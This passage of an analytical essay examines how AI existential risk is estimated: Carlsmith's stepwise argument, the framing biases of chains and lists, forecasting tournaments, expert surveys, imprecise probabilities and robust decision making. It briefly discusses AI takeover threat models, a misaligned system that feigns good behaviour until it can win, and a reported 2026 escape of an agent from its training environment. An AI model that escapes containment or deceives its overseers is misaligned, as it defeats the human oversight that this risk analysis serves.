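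Carlsmith knew about this problem and tried to estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened. He also rewrote the argument with three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in the original six steps.

Assuming that the earlier steps have happened doesn't always make the later ones more likely, though. If AI systems had just done a trillion dollars of damage, governments might agree to bans they wouldn't consider now. Carlsmith expects public reactions of this kind, which is one reason he gives only a 40% chance that serious damage would lead to humanity permanently losing power.

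### One route or many

The second error depends on how a forecaster describes the problem. Suppose that an AI takes over only if it is misaligned (probability 0.5), *and* nobody detects the misalignment in time (0.5), *and* it is strong enough to win (0.4). For one system, the chain of "ands" gives 0.1. Now suppose that five companies each build such a system. Catastrophe happens if the first takes over, *or* the second, *or* any of the others. If the five cases are independent, the probability that none takes over is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the chance of catastrophe is about 41%.

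Survival now depends on a long chain of "ands", because the first system has to fail, and the second, and so on through all five. If each system has a 10% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. But if all five share the same training methods and face the same defences, they may all succeed or all fail, and the chance stays at 10%. To choose between these figures, a forecaster needs to know how much the systems have in common, as well as whether the argument is a chain of "ands" or "ors".

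*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, by the forecaster Eli Lifland, argues that Carlsmith's framing makes readers underestimate the risk. Carlsmith breaks down how a catastrophe could happen, but Lifland would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, because avoiding disaster until 2070 isn't enough if the danger continues in 2071. A reader of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* similarly objected that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence."

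Carlsmith replied under the *Draft report* that refusing to break a claim into parts can hide how many things have to be true. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that lists of alternatives have their own bias. If twenty independent routes to disaster each have a probability of 2%, the chance that at least one happens is 33%. If someone who dislikes very small numbers puts each at 5%, the chance rises to 64%. A pessimist can also raise the estimate by listing more routes, just as a sceptic can lower it by adding steps that must all happen.

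### Vague concepts and one-sided arguments

Nuño Sempere, who forecasts with the group Samotsvety, thinks confident estimates of doom are too high. He gives three main reasons in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*.

His first reason is that long arguments built from imprecise concepts often fail when applied to the real world. He compares them to the case for funding government entirely with a land tax. The supply of land is fixed, so the tax shouldn't discourage anyone from producing it. But officials have to measure what the land alone is worth, and this can introduce inefficiency. Similarly, many of the early arguments about AI that persuaded Sempere were about an idealised reasoner or a program that rewrites itself. He isn't sure which of those worries apply to the systems companies now train.

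His second reason is that people who find the danger plausible spend years improving the arguments for it, while people who find it silly work on something else. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 people who hear the case put the risk at 1% and leave, and the other 100 put it at 30% and join the field. A survey of the field would give 30%, though the average across everyone who heard the case is about 4%. Carlsmith acknowledges that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it.

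This is a good reason not to tally the unanswered arguments on each side, but it isn't a reason to think any particular argument is wrong. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters notes that defenders of evolution also compiled long lists of replies to creationists, and the defenders were right. People leave a field for many reasons, and some of the 900 may have left without thinking about the case for long.

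His third reason is that he distrusts the community in which these arguments spread. He notes that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, a centre of that community, often come to think the risk is higher. He argues that cutting people off from their normal surroundings makes them more likely to accept unusual beliefs, whether or not the beliefs are true. Some of his distrust comes from his own time at a rationality camp for young people, and he doesn't necessarily expect that experience to generalise.

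Sempere, a critic of high estimates, put the chance of doom at about 10%, and the chance that people could build Carlsmith's kind of system by 2070 at about 40%. If nearly all of the 10% came from such systems, his estimates imply a 25% chance of doom once they are possible. The 40% now looks far too low. If he raised it to nearly 100% and kept the 25% the same, his overall estimate of doom would also be about 25%.

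### Bates's simulated worlds

A single estimate for each step also hides how unsure people are about it. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed human-level AI would be invented. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from AI that had escaped control. Bates then simulated 5,000 possible worlds by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the answers. The typical result, measured by the geometric mean of the odds, was only 1.6%. About half of the worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more.

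An example with only two steps shows where the low figure comes from. Suppose each step is equally likely to have a probability of 3% or 33%. The four possible products are 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.9%. Three of the four are below 1%, because one low probability is enough to bring the product below 1%.

But the average of the four products is 3.24%, which is the square of 18%, the average for each step. Someone who doesn't know which of the four is right should bet at 3.24%. Readers of *Dissolving AI Risk*, the essay's Effective Altruism Forum version, pointed out that the overall probability in Bates's simulation is likewise the ordinary average, about 9.7%. The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few very low answers. When Bates removed the most extreme answers, the figure rose to about 7%.

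Bates explicitly assumes that every step has to happen, that answers to different steps are unrelated, and that people build only one dangerous AI. The second assumption is doubtful, because someone who thinks alignment is hard will often also think that a misaligned AI is hard to contain, and picking answers from different people at random removes that correlation. The third assumption matters even more, as the example of the five companies shows.

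The spread is still useful for deciding what to investigate. Suppose a bad electrician wired some of the houses on a street. Those houses have a 50% chance of fire each year, while the rest have a 1% chance. A buyer who knows only that the average risk is 10% should find out who wired the house before choosing how much insurance to buy. Bates concludes that researchers should put more effort into finding out whether the danger is high or low, and especially whether people could contain a misaligned AI.

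### A tournament on the end of the world

Asking many people at least prevents one person's mood from deciding the answer. The most careful attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 *superforecasters* and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, disease and nuclear war. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run for American intelligence agencies.

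Participants made forecasts, discussed them, and could earn money by persuading others. Nobody can reward a correct forecast of extinction, so on the long-range questions the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall results. The figures for AI come from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

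| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

The two groups' estimates overlap more than a comparison of their medians would show. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, lower than the typical superforecaster's estimate, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. So the AI experts disagreed more with each other than the typical expert did with the typical superforecaster.

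Months of discussion hardly narrowed these differences, even with money at stake. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) announcement, participants blamed slow written exchanges, the effort that good notes took, and loyalty to their teams. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a second attempt, in which 22 people looked for questions about the years to 2030 whose answers would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor report that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

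It is hard to know whom the experts represented. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to believe strange things, or unusually interested in the end of the world, as one commenter suggested.

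### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed far more people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents were asked for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same result, and their median was 10%. The second scenario is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. Presumably the extra detail made the danger easier to imagine.

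The dates varied even more. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but an even chance that machines could fully take over every *occupation* by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the wording probably explains most of that 69-year difference.

FRI found the largest effect in a survey of the public, where estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. People who want to say that something is very unlikely tend to choose a number that looks small in the format they are given, and 1% looks small as a percentage. Experts and superforecasters think about probabilities more often, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but even an effect a thousand times weaker could change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

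Newer surveys have had problems too. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, offered its members a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey* criticizes the question for giving them no way to reject all three. The question also asked members to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI progress, which isn't the same as giving the chance of each scenario. FRI corrected its report after critics pointed this out, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

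### How well forecasters have done

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be scored by September 2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that present trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the rule that trends continue.

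Both superforecasters and experts underestimated recent progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. Both groups expected much faster progress than occurred in capturing carbon dioxide and making clean hydrogen, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

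These mistakes are not enough reason to dismiss the superforecasters' low estimates of risk, because only part of such an estimate depends on dates. Suppose that in 2022 a superforecaster saw a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2100 and a 1.52% chance that it would then cause extinction, which gives an overall risk of 0.38%. If the superforecaster now regards human-level AI by 2100 as certain and changes nothing else, the estimate should rise to 1.52%, about half the AI experts' 3%. Correcting the dates alone would raise an overall estimate of 0.38% to 3% only if the superforecaster had started with about a 13% chance of human-level AI by 2100.

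Skill at short-term forecasting doesn't seem to carry over to forecasting long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so nobody can pick the right estimate of that risk by looking at who scored highest. The test was also narrow, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored people who expect little to change.

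Evidence on long-range forecasts of any kind is scarce. Most research on superforecasters, which Philip Tetlock pioneered, covers questions that resolve within about two years. His 2023 paper with colleagues, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. The specialists did better at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Expertise therefore sometimes helps over decades, but forecasters had earlier cases to learn from in both subjects.

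Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have moved a lot in a short time. Grace and colleagues' survey gave a date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than a similar survey had given one year before. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) finds that individual forecasters generally moved their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026.

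Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth round of forecasts, collected in April and May 2026. The panel predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model, already close to both forecasts.

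The same panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. FRI defines AGI strictly, as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Since the first round nine months earlier, panel members had also raised their estimates of how much AI would change society by 2040, superforecasters more than experts.

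The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project uses this term for AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The project's next update moved the dates only slightly earlier.

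Forecasters should change a forecast when they learn something new, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues had done in 2025, when progress looked slower and they moved their dates later. But if forecasters could predict the direction of their next change, they should already have made it. When a median forecast moves by about a year and a half within three months, any single date needs a wide margin of error. A forecaster could also be exactly right that companies will have an automated coder by mid-2028 and still have no special insight into what AI will do afterwards, including whether the transition will be peaceful.

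### Whether governments should use these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, conclude that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide governments. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past cases, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they know how the size of an impact relates to its frequency, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's judgement, which is worth trusting only if they have a good record on similar questions.

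Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good forecasting record wouldn't show skill at judging very small risks. They compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that if the two answer different questions, it would take about a hundred million questions under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better one scored higher.

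This overstates the difficulty. If both forecasters answer the same questions, luck affects their scores almost equally, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. A research institute could run a contest of that size, but the questions would have to be about events like floods, coups and bankruptcies, and someone who judges those well might still be wrong about AI.

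Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. Under one common rule, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so it seems safer to err on the high side. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low because, they argue, those who want to restrict people's freedom have to justify their numbers first.

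That position concerns the burden of proof, and it is weaker as a claim about the risk itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented on the essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways", because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. To support their claim, Narayanan and Kapoor would need the same kind of theory or past cases that they demand from the people they criticise.

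Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for unique events can be useful to governments. According to a summary of the paper, these probabilities let people track who has predicted AI progress accurately, and officials can use them alongside scenarios and other tools. The first advantage applies mostly to capabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor agree are worth forecasting. But a vague phrase isn't necessarily safer than a bad number. In an example Narayanan and Kapoor give, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Without the number, her listeners would not have known how worried she was.

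Even with an accurate probability of doom, a government wouldn't know what to do, because it would also need to know how much each policy would change the risk. Carlsmith's method is more useful here than his total. If inspections halved the probability that systems in use would seek power on a large scale, and didn't change the probabilities of the other steps, they would halve the total, whether it started at 1% or 40%. People who disagree widely about the total could still investigate together whether inspections would work that well.

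## What follows from not knowing

Published estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and no forecaster has a record that shows which estimates to trust. This uncertainty is not a reason to relax or to expect disaster, though some people treat it as one or the other. It can still affect what it makes sense to do.

### Cowen's case for agnosticism

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the Free Press version of his 2023 essay, Cowen argues from the history of technology. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw that the printing press would help bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, or that it would one day spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era had much idea where it would lead either. Although he thinks people can predict only the short-term effects of such technologies, and those imperfectly, Cowen would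 still choose to have the printing press and fire.

He also explains why thoughtful people talk themselves into expecting a catastrophe. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so anyone can tell a story in which everything ends, but it is much harder to describe how millions of people, firms and governments will adjust to a new technology. The longer people argue about the distant future, the more pessimistic they become, whether or not they have learned anything about it.

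Cowen argues that even if we refused AI because we can't tell whether it would end well, we couldn't keep the world as it is. Their country's dominance and the lack of radical technological change have sheltered most living Americans, and he thought at least the lack of technological change was about to end. Refusing AI would therefore lead to a different uncertain future, possibly without AI's help against other dangers. This is the best part of his case, because many people who warn about AI describe the risks of building it and say little about the risks of refusing it.

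*Where's the foom?* quotes Cowen's request that people worried about AI produce a refereed paper in a leading science journal with "a formal model or calibration of some sort" showing that the risk is high. Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023) prints an answer in which GPT-4 listed a 2018 paper on malicious uses of AI but noted that the paper had no such model. In a podcast interview excerpted in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, Cowen contrasted AI risk with COVID and climate change, where anyone can look at the models and researchers test them against data.

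Readers have since answered with three papers, including Carlsmith's report. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive model but acknowledges that forecasting is especially difficult without historical precedent. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner examine extinction alongside economic growth. The newsletter Faster, Please! gave "Shut it down" as its own interpretation of their paper.

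A formal model of AI risk mostly shows what follows from its author's guesses, because nobody has a tested theory of what goals a superintelligence would have. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere alight. They had well-tested theories of how much energy fusing nitrogen would release and how much would escape as radiation, so they could compare the two. Nobody has published a well-tested model showing that the transition to superintelligence will go well either, which counts against confident optimism.

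### The same mistake in both directions

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody can predict anything about a situation, it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, people wouldn't know what to expect, and they wouldn't find that comforting. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as uranium or converts to their religion, and perhaps only one would involve killing everybody. That wouldn't make the chance of death 1%. Likewise, counting an AI's possible goals doesn't give the chance that people will flourish.

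Alexander also recalls doctors who said early in the pandemic that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people. They were treating a lack of studies as evidence that it couldn't.

Alexander is a little unfair to Cowen, who expected much disruption and had funded some alignment research. But Cowen did call extinction a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine." Any future described in enough detail is unlikely, but extinction is a large group of futures. If there are a thousand detailed futures with a probability of 0.1% each, and everybody dies in 300 of them, the chance of extinction is 30%. We can't infer how many futures end in extinction from our uncertainty about each one.

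Cowen also makes forecasts. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and he wrote in 2023 that he didn't think any form of international cooperation was possible. If nobody can foresee the medium term, these forecasts deserve as much doubt as Yudkowsky's.

The opposite mistake is to argue that a superintelligence will be a disaster because nobody can predict what it would do. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver must stop, not just slow down. That is good advice because the driver knows there is a canyon nearby. Equally thick fog on the plains of Kansas would give the driver no reason to fear a cliff. The comparison fits AI only if there are good reasons to think a cliff is near, and those reasons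 have to come from evidence about goals, bargaining and control.

Ignorance doesn't justify a probability in the middle either. Alexander suggests giving 50% to a statement one is totally uncertain about, such as "bloxors are greeblic". This again relies on the principle of indifference, which gives different probabilities depending on how people list the possibilities.

### Whether success or failure is the default

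Defenders of high estimates have a better argument than ignorance alone. They distinguish activities that succeed by default from those that fail by default. Commercial flights succeed by default because a crash usually takes several independent failures, such as bad weather, a lost radio link and a pilot who misses a step on the checklist. A long computer program nearly always fails the first time someone runs it, and fixing one bug doesn't help much if several others can each make it crash. If building superintelligence is more like running a new program, a forecaster can expect failure without knowing what will cause it.

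Suppose each part of a system has a 10% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. A plane crashes only if all four of its safeguards are faulty, so its chance of crashing is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. A program works only if all twenty of its parts are sound, so its chance of failing is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Now suppose a forecaster isn't sure about the 10% and thinks the fault rate is equally likely to be 1% or 19%.

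| | Chance of failure if the fault rate is 10% | Chance of failure if it is equally likely to be 1% or 19% |
|---|---|---|
| Plane, which fails only if all 4 safeguards are faulty | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Program, which fails if any of 20 parts is faulty | 88% | 58% |

Doubt about the parts makes the plane look more dangerous and the program more promising, but flying is still safe and the program will probably still crash. A critic who tells a pessimist "you can't be that sure" has a point, and might bring an estimate of 88% down to 58%. To bring it down to 1%, the critic would have to show that the activity is more like flying. In this example, the unknowns are as likely to be good news as bad. But if a company's security engineers don't understand the system they are protecting, most of what they have missed is probably bad news, so admitting this should raise their estimate of the danger.

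People tend to fail when they try something for the first time or when a capable opponent is trying to make them fail. Building a superintelligence would be a first attempt, and a misaligned one would be a capable opponent. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and sees no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). This is a good reason not to treat AI as if it had aviation's safety record, but it doesn't show that the methods will fail, just as the lack of studies on the coronavirus didn't show that it couldn't spread.

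Better evidence would come from seeing what happens when one safeguard fails. AI development is starting to work like aviation if a second safeguard nearly always stops the harm and engineers regularly find faults that a separate team has hidden in a model. Harm that continues until somebody happens to notice it is evidence against this, as is the hacking incident that Anthropic discovered seven months after it happened. Developers could collect both kinds of evidence now, but only about systems weaker than a superintelligence.

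An activity can also move from one group to the other. Flying was once extremely dangerous but became safe because engineers and investigators learned from decades of crashes, none of which killed more than a tiny fraction of humanity. People could make AI safe in the same way if its early failures are small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from. The disagreement about whether there will be only one try is largely about whether early failures will meet those two conditions.

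The default outcome may also be different for peace than for human control. Both sides would lose heavily in a war, and several things have to go wrong before one starts, such as a bad misjudgement of strength or a sudden power shift. Humans could lose control without any such failure, because firms and governments gain from each decision they hand over to AI, and stopping them takes constant effort. A forecaster could therefore reasonably expect both peace and human disempowerment by default.

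### Ranges in place of single numbers

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. With *risk*, people know the probabilities, as they do at a roulette table. With *Knightian uncertainty*, they may know what could happen but have no sound basis for giving it a probability. Someone who opens the first restaurant of a new kind knows that it could succeed or fail, but has no similar restaurants from which to estimate the odds. Under *deep uncertainty*, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the possible outcomes or their probabilities. The transition fits this description, since people disagree about whether AI resembles a rival state or a new tool, and the transition could end in ways nobody has thought of.

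Some philosophers and statisticians think that a single number misrepresents such a state of mind. They use *imprecise probabilities*, which are sets of credences. Someone might say that the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 60%. On one interpretation, this means they would pay up to 1p for a ticket that pays £1 if the catastrophe happens, would sell the same ticket for 60p or more, and don't have to trade at any price in between. An agnostic in Cowen's position could hold such a range, but that would differ from calling the danger distant, because the range includes probabilities that almost everyone would find frightening.

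To take account of new evidence, one applies Bayes's rule to every credence in the range. Suppose researchers observe something that is three times as probable if catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. The odds at each end of the range are multiplied by three:

| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 1% | 60% |
| After evidence that favours catastrophe 3 to 1 | 2.9% | 82% |
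| After evidence that favours safety 3 to 1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| After ten independent pieces of evidence that each favour safety 3 to 1 | Below 0.001% | 0.003% |

The alarming observation widens the range from 59 percentage points to 79, so learning something relevant can leave a person with a vaguer answer. But enough evidence in the same direction narrows the range, as the last row shows.

This makes the main objection to imprecise probabilities more serious. The narrowing in the table depends on everyone agreeing that each observation favours safety by 3 to 1. Suppose optimists read friendly behaviour that way, while pessimists think a dangerous system would behave just as well until it could win. If a range includes both interpretations, its low end falls but its high end stays at 60%, however many friendly conversations people have. And if the range runs from 0% to 100%, no ordinary evidence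 can narrow it, because Bayes's rule never moves a credence of exactly 0% or 100%.

Defenders can reply that giving a range that stays wide is honest when the evidence doesn't distinguish between the theories. A single number such as 20% would hide that. But the ends of the range need reasons too. Someone who says "1% to 60%" has ruled out 0.1% and 90%, and Barnett's co-authors or Yudkowsky could ask why.

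A wide range of credences also makes it harder to choose. If a policy is worthwhile only when the danger is above 10%, a person whose credences run from 1% to 60% can't tell whether to adopt it. Some people then act on the highest credence in the range, which would justify almost any precaution if it is high enough. Another approach is to look for options that do well across the whole range.

### Choosing without agreeing on the odds

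Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, then at the RAND Corporation, set out such an approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They call it *robust decision making*. Analysts start from the available choices instead of a forecast. They use a computer to calculate how each choice would perform under thousands of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and try to improve it for those conditions. They prefer an option that does acceptably well in almost every case to one that does best only in the future they consider most likely.

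The table gives a much simpler example with invented scores. Zero means everyone dies, and 1,000 means people safely get all the benefits of superintelligence. Inspections slow development slightly, which takes off 4 points. If AI is dangerous by default, inspections have about an even chance of catching the problem in time. A fifty-year ban scores 600 whether or not AI is dangerous by default.

| Choice | Score if AI is safe by default | Score if AI is dangerous by default | Expected score if the chance of danger is 1% | Expected score if it is 60% |
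|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build at full speed | 1,000 | 0 | 990 | 400 |
| Build under inspection | 996 | 500 | 991 | 698 |
| Ban for fifty years | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

Building under inspection has the highest expected score whenever the chance that AI is dangerous by default is between about 0.8% and 80%. Two people who put that chance at 1% and 60% can therefore agree on inspections without settling who is right. Inspections also have the smallest worst-case *regret*, which is the difference between a choice's score and the best score available in the same conditions. It is 100 points for inspections, 400 for the ban and 600 for building at full speed.

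This agreement depends on inspections working. If they catch the problem in only one case in ten, the score of 500 falls to 100. Building at full speed is then best if the chance of danger is below about 4%, inspections are best between 4% and 44%, and the ban is best above 44%. People who disagree about the danger would again disagree about what to do. Robust decision making is still useful here because it shows how much the choice depends on inspections. A government can't test whether the world will end, but it can deliberately hide faults and check whether inspectors find them.

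Cowen could object that the option in the last row isn't really available. If one country bans superintelligence and another builds it at full speed, the country with the ban faces the scores in the first row and gets fewer of the benefits. This is a fair objection to a national ban. It also applies to an international ban if governments wouldn't agree to one or keep to it. Judging whether they would requires a political forecast, and what they do may depend on what people expect.

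### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast about people can change the outcome it predicts. Social scientists call this *reflexivity*. Suppose that warnings of greater danger lead people to take more precautions, so that if forecasters publish a probability of disaster f, and people believe it, the true probability becomes 0.5 − 0.4f. If they publish 50%, the true probability falls to 30%. If they publish 10%, people take fewer precautions and it rises to 46%. The only forecast that remains correct once people believe it is about 36%.

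Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Suppose two governments would prepare to strike first if they expected a war over AI, making the chance of war 60%, but would hold back if they expected peace, making it 10%. A forecast of either 60% or 10% would then be correct if both governments believed it. Nobody could tell which was right by studying AI, because that depends on what the governments believe.

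Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief." It could be self-fulfilling if it led people to abandon precautions or to race because they thought they had nothing to lose. But warnings can also lead to precautions, as fear of nuclear war did, and his company offered another example by the end of 2026.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for a slowdown, partly because he was concerned that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company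 wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Because it acted on what it expected to happen, this is a clearer case of reflexivity than a reaction to an accident would be. Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI would measure progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. The company hasn't said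 where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to one that didn't. It says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment.

Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's main aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public good.

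These steps have done little so far to delay powerful AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout a period of very fast progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei has also proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly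 worse. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures don't independently confirm Lifland's.

The steps could still matter if they lead to larger ones. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that six weeks is very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that gives up part of such a small lead provides some evidence that it means what it says, whereas a proposal with no limit and no inspector requires almost no sacrifice from those who make it. Cowen's doubts about international cooperation look somewhat weaker than they did in 2023. Besides the British plan, there are American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomes. But a hotline and a call for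 an agreement are still far from a treaty that limits what anyone may build.

In his essay, Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says the right choices can make the risks "very small." This is a conditional forecast, which leaves open how likely people are to make those choices. Others dispute even the conditional claim. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that care will be enough for later ones.

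An unconditional forecast has to include a judgement about what people will do. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of disaster at 10% with a binding and effective international agreement and 40% without one. If the chance of an agreement is 5%, the overall chance of disaster is 38.5%. If the announcements of 30 November persuade the forecaster to double the chance of an agreement to 10%, the chance of disaster falls to 37%, and it would fall to 31% if an agreement became 30% likely. The forecaster could make these changes without learning anything about how superintelligence would behave.

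Forecasts would therefore be more useful if they gave separate figures for a world with no slowdown, one with short waiting periods and one with a binding agreement. Readers could then see which part of a forecast concerns machines and which part concerns politics, in which AI researchers have no special expertise.
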